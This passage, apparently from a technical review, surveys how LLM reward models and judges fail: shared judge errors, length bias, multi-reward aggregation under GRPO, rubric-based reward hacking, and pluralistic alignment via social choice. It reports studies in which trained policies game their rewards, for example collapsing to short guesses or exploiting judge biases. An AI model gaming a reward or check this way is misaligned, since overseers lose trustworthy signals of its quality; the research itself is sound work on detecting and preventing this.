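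Nobody has yet isolated the cause of these shared errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests that they arise because developers train on much of the same internet text, tune their models on similar human preferences and use similar architectures. He compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events, and all three overestimated the chance that things would happen. Across five topics, their average errors correlated at 0.87 with those that human forecasters had made before ChatGPT existed. This would make sense if the models had learned the errors from human writing, but five topics are too few to establish that they did.

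A language-model judge that shares a mistake with the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on the answers of 39 models and found that every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from a larger, more accurate Llama model. A panel of judges that all resemble the policy would tend to mark the same errors as correct.

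Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether the problem persists with current models and a different kind of judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared recent models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language-model judges gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies made the same errors too.

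The judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels on every set of items with rating scales. This may be partly because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, so every judge working from those criteria missed them in the same way.

### Preferences that human raters have in common

Reward models also share errors that come from human raters, and changing the base model does not remove them. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Reward models that fit these comparisons well will learn this preference whatever their base model, and will score the longer answer about 0.41 points higher. At the exact optimum of training with a KL penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, that difference multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 58. Eisenstein and colleagues observed such amplification in their experiments,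 where Reddit summaries doubled in length.

Flattery can spread in the same way when people reward answers that agree with them. The training for OpenAI's GPT-4o update already rewarded users' approval, so a second evaluator based on that approval would probably not have caught the update's sycophancy.

Replacing people with language-model judges does not necessarily avoid the problem, because developers usually tune these models on human preferences. Goel and colleagues note that human annotators sometimes share such judges' preference for wordy text. Developers also tend to choose judges by how often they agree with human labels. If the raters favour long answers, a judge that also favours them will score well, and one that ignores length will look less accurate than it is.

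## Separate rewards and written criteria for different qualities

If every evaluator in an ensemble favours long answers, adding similar evaluators won't remove the preference. A developer who knows about it can add a separate reward for brevity. Developers can do the same for any quality that a score leaves out, by measuring it separately and training the policy on all the rewards together. This works only for omissions that somebody has noticed, and the developer still has to combine the rewards into one training signal.

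Training an image generator on a single score can miss declines in other qualities. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained one using only CLIP, a score for how well a picture matches its description. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but two measures of human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Training on those measures as well would have penalized the decline.

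An average can hide that a policy raised one reward at the expense of another, so Ba and colleagues also report the share of images that beat a baseline on every reward at once. Their own method reached 48.0% with two rewards and 17.1% with four. This measure still can't detect a loss in a quality that none of the rewards measure.

### From several rewards to one training signal

Most developers start with a weighted sum,

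$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n.$$

With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, a long correct answer earns 0.9 and a short wrong one earns 0.1. The weights stay fixed throughout training, so the policy will keep optimizing a reward that was a good guide at first even after it has stopped being one.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, replaced fixed weights with targets. Each reward model gets a target $\theta_i$, the average score beyond which it stops being a useful guide. The policy then stays as close as it can to the starting model while meeting the targets:

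$$\max_{\pi}\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \mu_i\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r_i] - \theta_i\big).$$

The multipliers $\mu_i$ act as weights that training adjusts automatically. Each one rises when its reward is below target and falls when it is above.

Finding the targets is harder. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one way, which is to train policies on a reward model alone and note where a more trusted evaluator's score begins to fall. The method therefore needs an outside measure of quality before it can start.

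Even fixed weights may not have the influence that a developer intends. Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one with the rest of its group. The result is the response's advantage,

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{sd}(R)},$$

where sd is the standard deviation within the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. When $R$ is a sum, the reward that varies most dominates the comparison. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost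 ignores the first.

They saw the consequences when they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability, and the readability reward varied more. Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one case it answered with a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A Japanese translation scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy, so the English sentence had the higher unweighted total, 1.56 to 1.09.

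Their remedy is to standardise each reward separately before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_i \frac{r_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_i)}.$$

In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 5, both correlations become 0.71. On the translation task, a language-model judge preferred the resulting model's translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% after training on the plain sum.

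*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same normalisation for a different reason. Suppose each of two rewards is 0 or 1 and a group has two responses, one of which earns nothing. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response earns one reward or both. With separate normalisation, the advantages double to −1.41 and 1.41 when the other response earns both, so earning both rewards counts for more. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch to keep their size stable as the number of rewards grows.

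Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, report that recent work on training with several rewards has mostly added them up and applied GRPO directly. They also mention that DeepSeek left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation for its V3.2 model. When they left it out themselves on a tool-calling task, a small model never learned the required output format. The model got the format right 76.3% of the time with plain GRPO and 80.7% with their method.

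Normalisation equalises the influence of rewards, whether or not their influence should be equal. If a reward's small differences are mostly noise, dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the noise along with any signal.

Gating, the last of the common methods, makes one reward conditional on another. The policy gets reward $k$ only if reward $l$ reaches a threshold $t$:

$$r_k' = r_k \times \mathbf{1}[\,r_l \ge t\,],$$

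where the bracketed factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

Liu and colleagues compared gating a reward with lowering its weight. They trained models on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and a small model nearly maximised it in about 100 steps while its accuracy dipped. In a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult contest. With separate normalisation, giving the length reward only for correct answers raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model had solved 55.4% of the problems and run over the limit 85.6% of the time.

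### Separate labels can hide one measurement

All these methods assume that the rewards measure different things. ArmoRM, an open reward model, has 19 output layers, or heads, with labels such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and honesty. Another network weights their scores according to the prompt and adds them up. In one analysis of 1,600 responses, 25 pairs of heads had rank correlations above 0.7. The correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, 0.86 between safety and honesty, and 0.84 between safety and harmlessness. The heads fell into about five groups.

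A developer who gives safety, honesty and harmlessness a weight of 1 each may be giving one underlying measurement a weight of 3. Any error in that measurement would then be counted three times in the total.

Correlation alone can't show whether a head measures the quality it is named for, because a good answer is often good in several ways. A better test uses pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality. On 200 pairs that human raters had scored very differently for helpfulness and about equally for everything else, the helpfulness head picked the more helpful answer 67% of the time. The safety and harmlessness heads each picked it 71% of the time, so the helpfulness label was of little use to a developer choosing a head. The verbosity head did much better on its own test, picking the wordier answer in 95% of pairs. Some labels are therefore reliable, but a developer needs a test of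 this kind to find out which.

Overlap also affects the targets in the constrained method. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the correlation between reward models significantly affects the point at which each one stops being useful, so a target found for one reward alone may be wrong when that reward is combined with others.

### Why training drifts towards the easier reward

Rewards can be distinct and accurate and still combine badly. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain this with a simple model of training. It has two rewards, each 0 or 1. The more important one is correctness, and the other could be brevity. For a given prompt, the policy can write a quick answer, a careful answer, or a useless answer that earns nothing.

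A quick answer always earns the brevity reward and is also correct with probability $\eta$. A careful answer earns both rewards with the same probability $\eta$. Otherwise, it earns only the correctness reward with probability $\rho$, and nothing if the attempt fails.

Now suppose that the aggregation rule is symmetric, meaning that it gives the same credit $f_1$ for correctness alone as for brevity alone, and that this exceeds the credit $f_0$ for earning neither. The quick and careful answers do equally well in the share $\eta$ of cases where they earn both rewards. In the remaining cases the quick answer is sure of one reward and the careful answer is not. The quick answer's average lead is therefore

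$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)(f_1 - f_0),$$

which is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1.

When $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the careful answer is correct 91% of the time and the quick one 10% of the time. Under a plain sum, the careful answer receives an average reward of 1.01 and the quick one 1.10.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO, if it follows its average update exactly, ends up choosing the quick answer with a probability approaching 1 from any starting point. In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45% chance of a careful answer, 5% of a quick one and 50% of a useless one. Careful answers become more common at first because they beat the useless ones. Once useless answers are rare, careful answers are compared mainly with quick ones, and the quick ones take over. The same thing happens without the division by the standard deviation. The proof doesn't cover separate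 normalisation, under which the outcome can depend on $\eta$, $\rho$ and the starting point. It also doesn't guarantee a fast takeover, which needs a million updates with some settings.

Neither reward in this model is wrong. The quick answer would be the better choice if correctness and brevity were worth the same, so the result is a failure only because the developer cares more about correctness. With true weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the careful answer is worth 0.83 and the quick one 0.19.

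GRPO can cancel the effect of using those values as weights. Suppose a prompt is so hard that all eight responses in a group are wrong, and four of them are short. Their scores then differ only because of brevity, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the short answers the same advantage whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001. The weight therefore has no effect on hard prompts, where the policy most needs to learn to be correct. This may be why Liu and colleagues saw so little effect from halving theirs.

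Li and colleagues propose a gate instead. With two rewards, it is

$$f = r_{\text{correct}}\,\frac{1 + \lambda\, r_{\text{brief}}}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. In the example, the quick answer now averages 0.10 and the careful one 0.505. If every response to a prompt is wrong, all the scores are 0 and the policy learns nothing, which is better than learning to be brief. Li and colleagues prove that training with this gate leads to the careful answer from any starting point, as long as it sometimes succeeds.

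They tested the rules on real models, using an exact check of the final answer as the correctness reward and giving a brevity reward to answers under 200 tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Share both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
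| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Targets with adjustable weights | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

Under every rule except the gate, the policy stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens. The gated policy kept most of the accuracy achieved by training on correctness alone, and its answers were 44% shorter. It also produced the most answers that were both correct and short, the outcome all the rules were meant to encourage.

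The minimum's failure is the surprising one, since it gives no reward for a short wrong answer. But it also gives no reward for a long correct answer, so the policy probably converged on short guesses, which were sometimes right, and was never rewarded for the longer reasoning from which it might have learned to be both right and brief.

A limit of 200 tokens is severe for mathematics. Liu and colleagues allowed 4,000, and their models stayed accurate even without a gate. A sum of rewards seems to fail more badly the more the easy reward conflicts with the hard one.

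In a harsher test, the second reward went to any negative answer, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. Training on a plain sum of the rewards made Qwen3-4B give negative answers every time, and its pass@4 was 0.041, compared with 0.632 for the gated model. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked almost as well as the gate on this model (0.616) but failed on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B (0.040). On the smaller model, every weight the researchers tried only delayed the collapse. Results were similar for program writing with a second reward for running time. A plain sum lowered pass@4 from the untrained model's 0.459 to 0.350, while the gate raised it to 0.595.

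All this assumes that the developer chooses the right controlling reward. If that reward is easy to exploit, the gate protects responses that exploit it. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone, measuring how far the policy moves from the starting model per token, and picking the reward that moves it least. Their reasoning is that shortcuts usually look very unlike the model's normal answers. The procedure picked correctness in every case they tried, and in mathematics the other rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far.

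However, it isn't a general test of trustworthiness. A reward that the starting model always earns would rank first because it wouldn't change the policy at all, even though it would measure nothing of interest. Li and colleagues warn that a small change in the policy doesn't guarantee agreement with what the developer wants. They also leave open what to do when several rewards deserve priority.

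Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, independently found the same failure with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Over five steps of one run, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. To fix this, they still sum the rewards but change the weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving.

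On three sets of competition problems, fixed weights cut Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 55.9% to 37.5%, while adaptive weights raised it to 60.7%. Format compliance was 94.4% with fixed weights and 70.2% with adaptive weights, so the adaptive weights are preferable for anyone who mainly wants correct answers. But the method gives more weight to whichever reward is lagging, and a reward can lag because it is hard or because it is badly designed.

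### Rubrics and the models that check them

Medical advice has no exact check that could control a gate, so developers often score it with a rubric. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge says that the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

This is a weighted sum of many small rewards, so a policy can again make up for low scores on the hard ones with high scores on the easy ones. The judge may also credit criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave something out.

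Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied it in others. Three more capable models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel that the policy never trained against.

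Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not at the previous check. They gave the panel the same responses and rubrics, and counted a new credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it. The measure is the share of newly credited weight that is wrong. Requiring unanimity makes the measure cautious, because it leaves out any mistake that even one panel member shares with the training judge.

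| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the criteria that the judge newly marked as met had not actually been met. The policy's performance also fell on HealthBench, an outside set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, where it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving on HealthBench when training ended.

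The weak judge had looked much better before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, it agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and gave undeserved credit on only 10.3%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the outcome of training depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. In one study it cites, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

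Policies also find some reward errors more easily than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases by adding a bonus to a judge's score whenever a response had a certain feature. On an instruction-following task, the policy began to exploit a bonus for particular words at around step 116, but a bonus for praising its own answer only at around step 478. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise had appeared less often in good answers. As the policy's answers improved, it therefore used the favoured words more, even before it discovered the bonus. In two of the eight settings, the policy never exploited the bonus.

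Mahmoud and colleagues classified the causes of more than 53,000 errors in which a judge wrongly credited a response with meeting a criterion. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had said it. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. A second judge, weak or strong, would probably make similar kinds of mistakes, though the researchers did not test combinations of training judges.

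### What a better judge cannot repair

Training with the strong judge fixed much of the first problem but revealed the second. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't have it.

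On a seven-point scale, the judges without rubrics rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02). These judges are also language models, and asking them about conciseness may have made them stricter about length. But language-model judges more often err in favour of long answers, so their preference for the untrained model is harder to dismiss.

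The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and under 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not rerun the training with rebalanced rubrics.

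More accurate checking doesn't help here, as an invented example shows. Someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, and the rubric has three criteria: the answer should say that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, that it can strain the kidneys, and that the person should check with a pharmacist. One answer makes only these points. Another makes them and adds a paragraph with a dangerous mistake about dosage. A perfect judge gives both full marks, because both meet all three criteria. The reward depends on the response only through the verdicts $g_k$, so anything that changes no verdict has no effect on training. If extra paragraphs sometimes meet another criterion, training rewards the policy for adding them, even when they contain mistakes that no criterion covers.

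*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a general model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world and the system's reward includes only some of them. The person prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing at once. If optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could score higher by lowering that attribute further and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded one.

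Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Finite attention limits the sum of their squares to 100, and none can go below zero. Suppose the service starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, then as the reward increases, total value first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

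Adding a reward for diversity would raise the final total to 17.3, but well-being would still end at zero. More rewards can therefore reduce the damage without protecting the qualities that remain unrewarded. In other cases, the loss can be much worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it has no limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, provided that every attribute must stay within a finite range whenever total value stays above any given level.

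The theory applies only partly to language models, because some qualities don't compete and training usually stops well before it reaches an optimum. For qualities that do compete, such as completeness and conciseness, Mahmoud and colleagues saw the change that the theory predicts.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. At each training step they ignore a random part of each rubric:

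$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k},$$

where $m_k$ is 1 for the criteria they keep and 0 for those they drop. All responses to the same prompt face the same selection, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then pays off only some of the time, while an answer that is better all round does well under any selection. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

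Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved results further.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure quality on separate test questions. Late in training, dropping about half the criteria raised the average quality score from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. They also tried the method on three rewards, for correctness, brevity and negative answers, and the policy exploited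 the last two, which were easy.

Dropout varies which of the listed criteria count at each step, so it can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can do better, at least in theory, by changing the rewarded attributes at regular intervals as the state of the world changes. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rubrics, adding criteria against specific faults and revising the list during training, but they did not test it.

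## Reward models for people who disagree

Disagreement between raters is harder to fix than a missing criterion, which a developer can add to a rubric once somebody notices the gap. People may want different things from the same answer, so the developer has to decide how much each view counts. Standard reward modelling weights these views implicitly, usually in the majority's favour.

In this invented case, a user writes that her mother has died and that she can't cope. Of 100 raters, 70 want secular comfort and 30 want religious comfort. The table shows how much each group likes four possible replies, on a scale from 0 to 10.

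| Reply | The 70 | The 30 | Average of all 100 | Less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Secular, with one line about faith | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Half secular, half religious | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6 |
| Religious | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 0 |

A majority vote picks the secular reply, which beats each of the others by 70 to 30. The secular reply with one line about faith has the highest average score. A rule that maximizes the score from the less satisfied group picks the half-and-half reply. With a separate reward model for each group, the developer can keep the secular and religious replies and show both, let the user choose, or give them out in a ratio of 70 to 30. These outcomes reflect different views of what a majority owes a minority, and none is a miscalculation.

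### What a single reward model learns

A standard reward model never sees the scores in the table. It sees comparisons, and in every pair 70 of the 100 raters choose the more secular reply. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that training fits a mixture of the groups' preferences,

$$p(A \succ B) = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u(A \succ B),$$

where $\eta_u$ is the share of the data that comes from group $u$. Here the mixture is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. That figure describes none of the raters, who are all certain of their choice.

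If the reward model can give every reply its own score, it ranks replies by their Borda score, as Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey. A reply's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to another candidate. The four replies score 0.70, 0.57, 0.43 and 0.30, so the purely secular one comes first, even though adding a line about faith would raise average satisfaction. The line would lower satisfaction by one point for each of the 70 and raise it by four points for each of the 30, but comparisons don't record how strongly people feel.

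Optimisation can then almost eliminate the reply the minority prefers. Suppose the starting model writes only the secular and the religious reply, equally often. The reward gap between them is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. At the exact optimum with a KL penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the religious reply still appears 30% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it appears about once in 4,800 replies. Many developers also reduce each set of votes to the majority's choice before training, so their reward models' training data contain no record of the disagreement.

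### Training for the least satisfied group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed learning one reward model per group and training the policy for whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}[r_u] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The developer chooses the number of groups but doesn't need to know which raters belong to which group. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each reward model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score, updates the policy to raise that score, and repeats.

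In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated the raters, using pairs of groups with opposed preferences. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. With ten majority raters for every minority rater, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. The next table shows how often the trained policies beat the starting model by each group's standards. The second figure in each cell is for the group that is in the minority in the last column.

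| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The group reward models appear to have learned from equal numbers of raters, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The second group gains between 2 and 8 points over that column. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 served as both the raters and the judge, so the result illustrates the idea but isn't strong evidence for it.

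One objection to the rule is that it ignores the size of a group, so it would pick the half-and-half reply even if one person in 100 wanted religious comfort. Another is that it compares scores across reward models, although each has its own arbitrary zero and may spread its scores differently. A group could control the training simply because its reward model gives low scores.

### Matching the share of people who prefer each answer

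Another approach keeps the disagreement instead of settling it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted set of reward models that is pairwise calibrated, meaning that for any two answers, the weighted share of reward models that score one higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The error is the average squared gap between the two shares.

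In the example, a secular reward model with weight 0.7 and a religious one with weight 0.3 are together perfectly calibrated on all six pairs of replies. A single reward model has to favor one reply in each pair. If it favors the majority's choice, it puts the share of people who prefer that reply at 1 instead of 0.7, a squared error of 0.09.

A small set of reward functions is enough for approximate calibration, for the same reason that a small poll can represent a country. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefers one answer, and the set consists of the equally weighted reward functions of $k$ randomly chosen people. The expected squared error is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 reward functions keep it to at most 0.01. Nobody can observe those reward functions directly, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general.

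The practical method builds the set of reward models one at a time. It fits a reward model to the vote shares, computes the remaining gap on each pair, trains the next model on those gaps, and readjusts all the weights. On four preference datasets, one of which used model-generated scores instead of human votes, two to four reward models usually had a lower error on new prompts than any single model that picks one winner for each pair could achieve. The gains tapered off at about six models.

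That standard is easy to meet in one respect, because an ordinary reward model can also output a probability of 0.7. Unlike a single model, a set lets a developer train a separate policy on each member. The experiments did not include this training, but the members' rankings of 100 candidate replies to each of 50 prompts differed considerably.

The members may not correspond to real groups. If half of the raters prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, the pooled votes don't show whether these are the same people. Recording who made each comparison helps. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

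Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can drop members that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. This keeps out extreme views, but it could also exclude a small minority with uncommon values.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Even a perfectly calibrated set doesn't settle what the user should see. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims:

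- **Overton pluralism** means showing the range of reasonable answers. The grieving user would read about both kinds of comfort. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism** means adopting a given perspective faithfully, so a user who mentions her faith would get the religious reply.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as some population would, here 70% secular and 30% religious.

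The aims can conflict. If users split 70/30 like the raters, giving everyone the secular reply suits 70% of them. Choosing replies at random in a 70/30 ratio suits only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²), though it gives religious users a 30% chance of a reply that suits them instead of none. Steering could suit everyone who states a preference. Matching a distribution therefore makes more sense for simulating a survey than for comforting a particular person.

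Each aim also has a weakness. Presenting a range of reasonable answers requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and a badly chosen range gives false balance. Steering by group can produce stereotypes. Distributional pluralism repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and a match for the whole population can hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but still matches the overall share of 50%.

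Sorensen and colleagues present evidence that standard post-training reduces distributional pluralism. But *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reports that much of the apparent loss of variety came from removing unhelpful text and merging points from separate answers into one longer answer.

Current models may still leave out many views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 1,208 people in the United States and asked each of them three of 60 questions on topics such as gun control and religion. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight language models represented them. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders' ratings averaged at least 4 out of 5.

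On average, each model covered 39% of the viewpoints on a question. Choosing the best of the eight models' answers for each viewpoint raised coverage to 69%. Combining models recovered many of the views that a single model left out, but none of the eight represented the remaining 31%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

Flattery can also narrow the range of views in an answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the points people made in real discussions and found that models covered fewer views after the user revealed a belief.

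### Social choice and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, including how to choose among these rules. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use the theory because they already combine people's preferences, often by ad hoc methods. They expect a deliberately chosen rule to be fairer, more widely accepted and, where questions have factual answers, more accurate. One of their proposals is to have several people rank the same replies, combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule, and train the reward model on the result.

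The choice of rule can change everything. In their example, 23 voters rank three options:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities also prefer B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), so the majority preferences form a cycle. The ranked pairs method drops the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, so B wins.

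Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for turning rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for any set of individual rankings and always gives a consistent order.
2. If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
3. The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.

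The Borda count fails the third condition. If we add a near-copy of B that every voter ranks just below B, and award three, two, one and no points, B now wins with 47 points to C's 35, although nobody has changed their mind about B and C. This matters for reward models, which rank by Borda score and learn from text full of paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes a training loss that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but the developer has to define "close".

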